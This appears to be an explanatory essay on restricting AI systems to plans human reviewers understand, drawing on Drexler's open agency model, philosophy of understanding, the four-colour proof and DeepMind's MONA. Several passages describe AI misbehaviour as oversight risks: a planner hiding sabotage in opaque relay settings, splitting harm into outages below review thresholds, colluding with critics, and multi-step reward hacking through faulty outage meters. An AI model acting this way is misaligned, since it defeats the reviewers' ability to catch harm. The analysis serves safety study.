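# Restricting AI systems to plans humans can fully understand, and what the restriction costs

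## The proposal to carry out only plans that people understand

The comprehension requirement is a proposed safety rule for very capable AI. An AI system may write a plan of action, but nobody may carry it out until human reviewers understand it. The rule is meant to prevent a system that plans better than people do from causing harm, deliberately or by oversight, where people would not notice. The drawback is that the rule will also block some good plans because nobody can understand them.

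Suppose a government asks an AI system (the planner) for a plan to rebuild the national power grid, and the planner returns 100 measures. A panel of grid engineers and officials reviews them for some months and can follow 90, such as building new lines, adding storage, and closing an old coal plant in year three. The other ten are clear as instructions. One of them, for example, changes the settings at 400 substations on the protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. But nobody on the panel can work out what these ten measures are for, and the planner's explanations do not help.

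Under the comprehension requirement, the panel must withhold approval. It can ask for a better explanation of the ten measures, or for a different programme that reaches the same goal by means it can understand. It should not strike out the ten and build the rest, because the coal plant may be safe to close only if the relay settings keep the grid stable without it. The remaining 90 measures are a new plan that the planner never put forward as complete, and the panel would have to review them as a new plan. The country bears any extra delay or expense if the substitute programme is slower or more expensive. But if the relay settings would have let someone black out the capital, the rule has prevented the blackout, and nobody will ever know.

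### Who proposes, who chooses and who acts

The rule assumes that a plan is written down before anyone acts on it, and that whoever wrote it cannot act on it without approval. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an arrangement with both properties. It contrasts this arrangement with a "unitary agent", a single system that forms its plans internally and also acts on them, so people may be unable to read its intentions. Drexler's earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as one rational agent.

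In an open agency, different parts do different jobs. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) explicitly assigns the choice to humans, with AI supplying evaluation and explanation. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Monitors report on the results, and the plan changes in response. For the grid, this would mean several competing programmes, critics looking for weak points in each, a panel that picks one, and contractors who build the first few measures before anyone commits to the rest.

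The division of labour makes plans partly readable. One system proposes changing the relays and another makes the change, so the plan has to describe the change in terms the second system can use. In a footnote, Drexler says that people may be able to read such descriptions too, "with caveats", and adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

That remark is close to the comprehension requirement but much weaker, because a good candidate for rejection can still win approval, whereas the requirement rules out any plan that people don't understand. In a later comment, Drexler wrote that evaluation should favour proposals whose clear explanations stand up to scrutiny, which is again a preference. In the same comment, he saw a strong case for tolerating uninterpretable messages among the models that develop and test a proposal, arguing that natural language is insufficient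 for design work even among human engineers. His more recent overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares the arrangement to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon. He writes that such projects work even though "no single person understands everything" in them.

The evaluators don't have to be human either. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so a very capable AI could fill any of them. The panel might then make the final choice while knowing little about the plan beyond what AI critics have told it. Its confidence would depend on the critics' independence from the planner. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that would make it hard for the critics and planner to collude: many systems, different histories, opposed objectives, few channels of communication, and single decisions rather than a long series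 in which they could learn to cooperate. If those conditions hold, the panel would have decent grounds for trusting the relay measure without knowing why it works, but the comprehension requirement, read literally, would still rule it out.

One commenter on the original post took the human boxes in Drexler's diagram for actual people and thought the arrangement was too slow. Another replied that nobody can check terabytes of machine instructions, so AI systems would have to do the evaluating. A third objected that a written plan is no evidence of its own honesty, and that engineers would also need to inspect the model's internal activity while it wrote the plan. This objection also applies to the comprehension requirement, because understanding a plan protects reviewers only to the extent that the plan describes what will happen.

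### How strong the rule is

Suppose the relay measure reads: trip after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5. Whether the panel "understands" this depends on what the word demands.

The weakest version of the rule requires only that the steps be readable. An engineer could drive to the substation and make the change, so the measure passes, as do the other 99. This version would stop a plan that consisted of machine code for the control computers to run, with no explanation of what the code does, but it would stop little else.

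A stronger version requires reviewers to understand the reasons for a plan: why 0.3 seconds, why these substations, and what would go wrong if the setting were left unchanged. The relay measure does not meet this requirement. An *opaque plan* is one whose reasons its reviewers cannot follow, even if they can read every step. The debate over the proposal is mostly about opaque plans.

The strongest version requires reviewers to understand a plan's consequences, including any that the planner's explanation leaves out. Faster tripping might protect the transformers, as explained, but also make it more likely that one disconnection sets off the next during a heatwave. A reviewer could understand the purpose of the change and still miss that risk. Taken literally, though, this version would forbid human plans too, since no engineer foresees everything a new grid will do. Its defenders have to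 specify how far ahead reviewers must see, and in how much detail.

The version that requires people to understand the reasons for a plan seems the most worth debating, because requiring only that they can read the plan would allow nearly every plan, and requiring that they foresee all its consequences would allow almost none. That version is still imprecise, since philosophers have several competing theories of what understanding is.

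### Restricting approval and restricting learning

Under the rule as described so far, the planner can propose any plan, and the panel discards those it cannot follow. Developers could also limit what the planner learns to do during training. MONA is a training method that does this by rewarding steps an overseer judges good in advance and giving no reward for their later outcomes.

A filter leaves the planner's abilities unchanged. If the panel's engineers learn enough in five years to follow the relay measure, they can approve it then, and the planner stays fully useful for work where nobody applies the filter. But the filter also leaves in place any skill at misleading panels that the planner has learned. A restriction on learning aims to keep that skill from forming, but it may also keep the planner from learning clever, harmless strategies, which would then be missing in every use.

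In practice one can turn into the other. If the developers train the next version of the planner on the panel's verdicts, the panel's approval becomes a reward, and the planner will learn to write plans that panels approve. Panels might understand those plans, or might only believe they do. Someone has to maintain the separation. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that developers today train a model and then deploy it frozen, and that they can keep doing this wherever it is useful. Rejecting a plan then does not change the planner.

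A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* gave a reason why people might be tempted to give up the separation between generating plans and evaluating them. Choosing one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. Even if evaluators could read four billion proposals, which is absurdly many, their choice would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes. The plan they chose would run to kilobytes at the least, so almost everything in it would come from the generator. The commenter suggested instead that the generator produce two proposals at a time and be told which is better, so that four billion proposals would yield two billion bits. This would give people far more influence over the plans, but only because their judgements would now steer the generator.

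The calculation is a weaker objection to the comprehension requirement than it looks, because a veto needs little information. One bit is enough to stop the relay measure. The calculation does suggest that a panel which only says yes or no will have few of its own preferences reflected in the grid, and that it depends heavily on the planner to offer a good plan that the panel can also follow.

### The cost in one line

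The loss from the rule has a simple definition:

capability cost = value of the best available plan − value of the best understood plan

The capability cost also includes the review, meaning the panel's months of work and any harm the delay does to the country. If the best programme the planner could write is worth 10 billion dollars and the best one the panel can follow is worth 8 billion, the capability cost is 2 billion dollars plus the cost of the review.

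"Value" here means what a plan would actually bring about, including harm, rather than what the planner claims for it. If the ten obscure measures would cause a disaster, then the 100-measure programme was never the best available plan, and rejecting it counts as a benefit of the restriction. The difference between the two values cannot be negative, because every plan the panel understands is also available.

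The right-hand term, the best understood plan, is the best plan the planner can find when it is limited to plans the panel can understand. It is not just the 90 measures left after the panel has crossed out ten. A capable planner might lose very little value under this limit, or it might lose a great deal. The definition doesn't specify how much, and any estimate needs a model of how a plan's value is related to its legibility (how easily a given reader can follow the plan and notice its errors).

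### Code that outruns its readers

Software companies already face a small version of the panel's problem. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes enter the product. A pull request is a modest plan, and a company can usually reverse a bad one, unlike a blackout. But with AI, writing a change now takes much less effort than reviewing it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI accounted for about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold,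 so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at around half.

The share of changes that the company later reversed declined slightly, and He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. They also warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single, unusually enthusiastic firm. They list "how much a human must understand before code ships" among the open questions.

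For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company about reviewing code and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said easier. Reviews fell short of what the respondent had wanted to do more often than before for 47%, and less often for 19%. Some 49% said that they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change, while 26% said less often. Reviewers can read the steps of such a change but cannot get the reasons for it from its author, so it is a small example of an opaque plan. These are self-reports from one company, and not all of them suggest that review has become harder. Respondents were evenly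 split on whether missing author reasoning had become a more frequent obstacle to review.

Newman and colleagues note that the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the open-source operating system Debian require human review of every change.

### Four views

Some would have AI systems carry out only plans that people understand, and would accept the loss of capability. Opponents think the loss is too large or the protection too weak. A third group would accept opaque plans that have passed trials or formal checks, and a fourth would teach people what the AI has discovered so that they can understand more plans. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody has settled how much capability would be lost, whether reviewers who say they understand a plan really do, whether developers can make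 a planner follow the rule, or whether rival companies and states would accept it. The answers also depend on how strict the rule is, and so on what counts as understanding a plan.

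## What it means for a reviewer to understand a plan

Suppose the planner explains the relay measure again, this time in a form an engineer can read. During a short circuit, generators cannot deliver their power, so they speed up. If the fault lasts too long, they fall out of step with one another and disconnect, causing a blackout. The heavy rotor of the old coal plant slows this process. Once the plant closes in year three, the other generators will fall out of step sooner, so the relays must cut off a faulty line after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5. An engineer on the panel reads this and says she understands. Philosophers disagree about what would make her right.

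### Grasping a correct explanation

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Someone may know Newton's laws, and have learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, without seeing how. Strevens thinks this person does not understand Kepler's laws. By the same standard, the engineer does not understand the relay measure if she can repeat the paragraph about rotors, and trusts it, but cannot see why a grid without the coal plant has less time to spare.

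The explanation must also be correct. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of that story, but they do not understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. Strevens accepts that they do understand it in a narrower sense of the word, though he thinks everyday speech almost never uses that sense. Suppose the paragraph about rotors is false, and the generators would stay in step at 0.5 seconds. The engineer then has only the narrow kind of understanding, but it would feel the same to her as the ordinary kind. So if the comprehension requirement uses "understand" in its ordinary sense, reviewers cannot tell by introspection whether they have met it.

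A related problem is that the planner's simplified paragraph treats 400 substations as if they were alike, when they are not. Strevens reads an idealisation like this as a claim that the missing details make no difference to the thing explained, so he doesn't regard its falsehood as a defect in itself. Economists who assume perfect rationality, for example, are in effect claiming that people's irrationality does not affect the outcome in question, which he notes is often far from obvious. An engineer who accepts the simplified paragraph therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, that no difference between the substations matters. If a dozen of them are much older than the rest, she should check that claim first.

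### Being able to use the explanation

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why as a set of abilities. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation, put it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. She can also do this for cases that resemble the original but differ in some respect. The panel could use such cases to test whether the engineer understands the paragraph or has only memorised it. If the coal plant stayed open until year six, she should say that, as far as this explanation goes, the relays could stay at 0.5 seconds until then. If the government replaced the plant with an unpowered rotor of the same weight, she should say that the case for changing the relays would be much weaker.

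Hills and Strevens would disagree about a reviewer who grasps more than she can put into words. The philosopher Peter Lipton described someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but cannot say why. Lipton took this as understanding without an explanation. Strevens replies that the person grasps an explanation but cannot state it. A control-room operator who has spent a month with the relay settings on a simulator could be in that position. Strevens could say she understands why the grid fails at 0.5 seconds and holds at 0.3, while Hills would say she lacks one of the abilities that make up understanding. If the panel has to give written reasons for its approval, the operator's judgement will not be enough, even if it is better than anyone else's.

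The gap between the two accounts has since narrowed. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), Strevens treats grasping itself as a kind of ability. Roughly, a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. An engineer who has grasped what it means for generators to fall out of step should be able to spot it in a recording from a grid she has never seen, and an examiner can check whether she can.

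### Seeing what depends on what

Suppose the engineer passes all these tests but has overlooked the risk that, in a heatwave, one disconnection sets off the next. She understands why faster relays keep the generators in step, which the explanation was about, but most people would hesitate to say that she understands the measure.

Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* offers an account of understanding a thing, as opposed to understanding why something is so, and it fits this hesitation. A person understands a thing if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it, such as its causes and effects. She understands it better as the model becomes more accurate and comprehensive. On this account, missing the heatwave lowers the engineer's understanding of the relay measure even though her explanation is correct.

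Dellsén also counts knowing what does *not* depend on what as part of understanding. If the engineer learns that the city's water pumps have their own supply and will run whatever the relays do, her model improves, although she has learned no explanation. Reviewers need a lot of this knowledge, because they want to know what a plan won't affect as well as why it will work. His account therefore seems the best of the three for a panel. But it makes understanding a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough.

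None of this covers the planner's motives. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that philosophers speak of "grasping" how things fit together without explaining what grasping is. He proposed starting from the why-questions that people want answered. For the relay measure, "Why will this keep the grid stable?" and "Why did the planner propose it?" are separate questions. The paragraph about rotors could be true without being the reason the planner proposed the measure. Understanding the plan protects a reviewer from a bad motive only if the harm would have to come through effects on the grid that she can trace.

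### A proof that nobody can read through

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about a similar case, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. As Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts, the strategy is to assume that some map needs a fifth colour and to consider the smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed 1,482 arrangements of regions, at least one of which that map would have to contain. A computer then confirmed that the map could not contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth colour. The strategy takes a paragraph to state, and a person could repeat any single step of the calculation, but nobody could work through all the steps in a lifetime.

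The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem (4CT) changed what counts as a proof. People had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read it through and check it, but he wrote that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". He concluded that people know the theorem through something like an experiment, since their confidence in it rests partly on confidence in a machine. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) point out that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. They use the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction, in which a proof is *locally* surveyable if people can check each step and *globally* surveyable if they can grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. In these terms, mathematicians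 could survey the four-colour proof globally but not locally.

The panel had the opposite problem with the planner's original programme. It could read each of the 100 measures but could not see why they added up to a working grid. A grid plan that resembled the four-colour proof would have a clear strategy but rest on, say, two million simulated faults, too many for anyone to check. A rule that reviewers must understand the reasons for a plan would block the original programme. It could allow the simulated plan, provided the panel understood why those two million faults cover every case that matters. If the faults were only a large sample, they would show only that the plan had done well in trials, which is a different kind of support. Paulson (2023) makes the same distinction in mathematics in *When is a computer proof a proof?* He accepts that people take the four-colour proof partly on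 faith, but notes that nobody accepts the extensive calculations favouring the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as a proof.

Tymoczko's critics thought he had overstated the computer's importance. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it, since a proof that someone cannot follow may still be a proof in the ordinary sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that calculation by hand also relies on experience, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

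Teller's point is sound for proofs but doesn't help a panel much. A plan can be good even if nobody understands it, just as a proof can be correct, but the panel doesn't know which plans are good. The comprehension requirement exists so that the panel can check them. Prawitz's point is a bigger problem for defenders of the rule, and the history supports it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem that mathematicians could read from beginning to end. The proof was wrong, but according to Quanta Magazine, nobody showed this for 11 years. Appel and Haken's proof had small errors in the large part that people had worked through by hand.

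Even a correct proof with a clear strategy can leave people unsure *why* the theorem is true. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, called the theorem "not yet fully understood" after he and three colleagues had produced a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements. Carsten Thomassen, one of six researchers who published another computer proof in March 2026, with 8,202 arrangements, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer. E. R. Swart, an early critic of Tymoczko, replied to this sort of complaint that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof that goes through all the cases. That seems right, and it applies to plans too. A panel can go through every case and be assured that the grid will hold without understanding why.

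### Whose understanding counts

Appel recalled that at an early presentation of the proof of the four color theorem, listeners over forty could not be convinced that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not be convinced that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct. What counts as following an argument depends on the reader, so a requirement that humans understand a plan must specify whose understanding counts.

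The strictest standard requires one person to understand the whole plan. An engineer might be able to do this for the relay measure, but probably not for a programme of 100 measures. Nobody understands the whole of an airliner, which is the usual example of something an organisation understands but no single member does. Engines, wings and flight software each have their own specialists. This standard would forbid most large projects that people already carry out.

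A team could instead divide up the plan, with five specialists each taking 20 measures and understanding them completely. The 100 measures form 4,950 pairs, but only 950 fall within one specialist's share. The other 4,000, about four in five, are split between two specialists. The link between the relays and the coal plant could easily be one of these. If so, the team would approve the programme without noticing its most dangerous interaction, even though its members understood every measure.

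Most of the 4,000 pairs won't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Aircraft makers handle this partly through design. They specify what each part must supply to its neighbours, so the engine's designers can ignore nearly everything about the cabin, and they make particular people responsible for the places where parts meet. A rule that accepts a team's understanding only when it covers the interactions too will favour plans that can be divided into nearly independent pieces. It will tend to exclude plans in which everything depends on everything else, even if each piece is simple.

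Whether a team can understand anything in the philosophers' sense depends on the account of understanding. Strevens describes grasping as direct apprehension by a mind, and a team has no single mind to do it. The abilities Hills lists are easier to share, since a team can answer a what-if question by passing it to the right member. Mathematicians already rely on each other in something like this way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that this social side of proof is philosophically important, with a mathematician's confidence in a result growing as colleagues accept it. But if each of five reviewers on the panel approves the relay measure because the other four seem happy with it, nobody has understood it.

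AI could also help the reviewers, as it did in a modest way with the new four-colour proof. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini caught "a few elementary mistakes". The researchers understood the argument that the AI checked, and they take responsibility for the final proof. Cases where the AI does the explaining are harder to judge. If an AI tutor spends a week with the engineer and she can then answer the panel's questions alone, she understands the relay measure, even though an AI taught her. If she can answer only by passing each question to the tutor, she doesn't understand it, like the person who only has it on good authority that Newton's laws entail Kepler's.

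Taking away all of a reviewer's software would be unreasonable, since engineers already use simulators that they could not replace with pencil and paper. She may use a simulator to find out what the generators do at 0.4 seconds, but she should know why that is worth finding out and what the result means for the plan.

### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, have definitions precise enough to calculate with. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define three properties from the point of view of a person who observes a robot:

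- A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects. The score falls as the distance between the plan and the nearest expected plan grows. A robot that takes a detour because its arm would hit a wall scores badly if the observer doesn't know about the arm.
- Behaviour is *legible* if it reduces the observer's uncertainty about the robot's model of its task, such as which goal it has. The score is inversely proportional to the ambiguity that remains.
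- The start of a plan is *predictable* if it leaves few ways to finish. The score is inversely proportional to the number of possible completions, so a start with one completion scores four times as high as a start with four.

The word "legible" is misleading here because in the planning literature it usually means that an observer can infer a plan's goal, whether or not anyone can follow the plan or notice its errors. A plan to black out the capital would be highly legible in that sense if everyone could tell its goal from the opening steps.

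Explicability is no substitute for understanding either. The relay measure would score badly merely because no engineer expected it, while sabotage that looked like routine maintenance would score well. A planner can raise the score by choosing a more ordinary plan or by telling the observer something that changes her expectations, and Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanation as the latter. In their notation, a set of messages μ helps if

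I(π, M + μ) > I(π, M)

where π is the plan, M is the observer's model of the robot, and I is the interpretability score. A false message could satisfy this inequality as well as a true one, and the book has a chapter on how the same methods can generate lies. The inequality therefore tests for something like Strevens's narrow understanding.

These scores also describe a different setting from that of a panel of tired engineers reviewing a 100-measure programme. Sreedharan and colleagues say that most work in the field assumes perfectly rational observers, and that the interpretability of whole plans, the kind decision-makers deliberate over, has received little attention beyond the generation of explanations.

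### What "fully" can mean

Nobody fully understands any plan in the literal sense, even one written by a human. Dellsén notes that only an exact copy of a thing would represent all of its aspects, and that the causes of most events go back to the beginning of the universe. He suggests that when people say someone understands a thing, they mean her understanding exceeds a threshold set by the context. A rule that determines whether a country may rebuild its power grid has to specify a reader, a time limit and a level of detail instead of leaving the threshold to context.

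The choice of reader matters because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. Protection engineers might follow the relay measure when the energy minister cannot. Without a time limit, nobody could say that a plan had failed, since the panel might understand it after another five years of study. The restriction could specify the level of detail by listing the effects that reviewers must be able to trace, such as any that might cut off more than 10,000 people for over an hour.

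Any such limit would let a planner that intended harm hide it in the details the panel had agreed to ignore. Dellsén remarks that the number of grains of sand on one of the Maldives is almost never relevant to understanding the 2016 American presidential election. Scientists can safely ignore such details because nobody arranges the sand to fool them. In a harmful plan, however, two hundred outages of 9,000 people each would all fall below the limit but together cut off 1.8 million. The level of detail should therefore apply to the plan's combined effects as well as to the effects of each step.

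A workable definition can take its breadth from Dellsén, its tests from Hills, and from Strevens the condition that the explanation be correct:

Reviewers understand a plan well enough if they can correctly explain why each step is there, say what would change if someone altered or dropped it, and trace the plan's effects, individually and together, to a stated level of detail. They must do this within a set time and without the planner answering for them.

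The reviewers are named people with stated training, and they may use software for calculations. A team meets the definition if at least one member can give these answers for each step and for each set of interacting steps. A reviewer who answers fluently from a false explanation does not meet it, even if she and her examiners believe she does.

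## The case for the restriction

If the panel cannot meet that standard for the relay measure, supporters of the comprehension requirement think it should reject the measure, however good the planner's forecasts look. Their argument has four premises:

1. A strong planner searches through plans that no person would think of.
2. When people have specified the goal imperfectly, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant, or it may exploit a mistake in the specification.
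3. Reviewers who do not understand the plan cannot tell which it is.
4. If the plan does exploit a mistake, the harm may be irreversible.

Supporters of the restriction conclude that people should keep to plans they can judge. Their argument is stronger for some plans than others because each premise holds only for some plans.

### Testing the premises

Game-playing programs are the clearest evidence that a search can find plans people would not. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled top Go players until after the game. But a plan nobody would have thought of may be easy to follow once somebody explains it. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that reviewers cannot understand some of these plans even after the best explanation the planner can give.

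A strange move that wins at Go is a good move, because the rules define winning exactly. Few goals outside games are defined so exactly. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine asking an AI system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. People might approve if it planned to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but disapprove if it planned to build robotic laboratories everywhere, which would run experiments quickly and badly damage the biosphere. Both plans could score well on finding a cure. Similarly, suppose the government scores each programme for the grid by the minutes of outage that substations report. The score would improve whether the relay measure reduced outages or cut off the equipment that reports them.

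In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) want agents to avoid degenerate solutions, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator, by understanding what their users intend. The comprehension requirement makes reviewers responsible for catching such solutions, because a planner that has misread the government's intentions can't be relied on to report its own mistake.

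The claim that reviewers cannot tell a brilliant plan from an exploit is too strong as it stands. They may have no proof either way, but the planner's record, trials and independent critics can all change the odds. Let *p* be the probability that an opaque plan exploits the specification, *G* the gain over the best understood plan if it does not, and *L* the loss if it does. Approving the plan is worthwhile on average only if

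(1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently p < G / (G + L)

Suppose the opaque programme would be worth 2 billion dollars more than the best one the panel understands, but an exploit would cause a blackout costing 200 billion. The panel should then approve it only if *p*, the probability of an exploit, is below about 1%, and a panel that can't follow the plan would probably struggle to justify so low an estimate. If the gain and the loss were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and a good record might be enough to justify approval. So the panel's failure to understand a plan is a reason to reject it mainly when the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain.

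On the 80,000 Hours podcast, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a dilemma in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Approving it to see what happens is reasonable only if people would notice a bad result and could undo it.

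Farquhar and colleagues list the conditions developers need to repair a system after it misbehaves. Somebody has to notice the bad behaviour, and the developers need a fix that doesn't break the system. They must also be able to switch the system off and replace it, and they have to do all this before it causes serious damage. The relay measure could meet these conditions if the grid company changed one substation at a time and could change it back within a minute. The company could not reopen the coal plant once it was demolished, so the case for the rule is much stronger for the closure than for a trial at one substation.

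### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed a way to build a similar restriction into an agent. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, he imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to serve its goal, whether or not anyone would approve.

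Arthur, the AI, acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, its human overseer, so the quality of its decisions depends on the weaker of the two. Christiano acknowledged that this is a drawback in chess, for example, where Arthur should make good moves but some of them will not look good to Hugh. He thought the limit on Arthur's decisions could still be high. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so the imagined Hugh can think for longer than the real one could, with help from assistants and powerful computers. He can also rate the small steps in Arthur's search for a move instead of the move itself. In time, Arthur could help to design a better overseer.

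In return, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do poor work, and somebody will soon notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the error. This argument assumes that Hugh's mistakes are more or less random. Christiano conceded that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might seek out actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. He proposed making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, since Hugh would not approve of a step that looked for errors in his ratings. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that did not pursue goals internally.

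Hugh's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 to waiting, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so Arthur waits. Developers who trained a planner on a panel's plain yes or no would make the same mistake as Hugh did with his first ratings, because a rejected plan would count the same whether it was only clumsy or would be catastrophic.

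### Supervising the process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, presents a broader version of the idea. It distinguishes two ways to train a machine learning system. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting the whole system until its results score well, or supervise the process, dividing the task into steps that people understand and judging each step directly. For example, developers could train an AI business adviser on the profits that followed each decision, and it would come to favour whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for examining them.

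Ought argues that supervising the process works where outcomes arrive too late to learn from, as with vaccines whose effects take decades to appear, and gives the system no outcome measure to game. People already trust some large projects on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having seen similar telescopes succeed.

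This depends on dividing the task into parts that make sense on their own, which Ought calls the fundamental problem. The grid programme would be hard to divide this way because the relay settings and the closure of the coal plant depend on each other. Ought also concedes that developers can almost always do better on any one measure by training the whole system end to end, but its parts then lose their clear separate meanings. Systems trained this way have replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

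### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned these ideas into a working training method in January 2025. They called it MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and their paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Some researchers try to widen the light by helping people judge more kinds of AI behaviour. MONA is instead meant to keep the agent inside the light by ensuring that training never rewards it for leaving.

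The restriction is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. Such a strategy is hard to catch because each step can look harmless, and the agent can use an early step to tamper with the evidence by which people judge later ones.

The usual way to train an agent by trial and error is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that lead to high reward. In its ordinary form, it trains the agent to choose the action *a* in each state *s* that maximises

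r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

where *r* is the reward for a step, E is the expected value over what may happen next, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it sets up a large reward ten steps later. MONA removes everything in the brackets and replaces it with an approval term, *A*:

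r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ)

*A* is an overseer's estimate of how much this action will help later. The optimisation is "myopic", or short-sighted, because it covers only the current step, even though the overseer's approval accounts for later effects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer predicted would be useful later.

A planner trained on a simulated grid might first choose which outage meters to install and then change the relays, with a final reward that depends on the meter readings. Under ordinary training, a good final reading also reinforces the choice of meters, so the planner can learn to install meters that miss outages. Under MONA, the reward for choosing the meters depends only on how the overseer judged them at the time, so the planner gains nothing later from choosing faulty ones, even if nobody realises they are faulty.

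Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Approval is still a weak point, because the agent can gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

This is also why the overseer must not base approval on the action's actual outcome. If the overseer ran the simulated grid to the end and then rated the meters by the final reading, that reading would affect the agent's reward through *A*, and the agent would again be rewarded for faulty meters. Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources the imagined Hugh could use. Under MONA, however, the overseer can spend months on research or ask the agent to explain itself, but must judge the action before seeing its results.

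### Tests that are too easy

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same rewards.

In one of these, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each specifying an input and the expected output, and another language model rewarded it for valid, correct tests. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered the problem. The team kept 500 of the dataset's 1,149 problems for evaluation.

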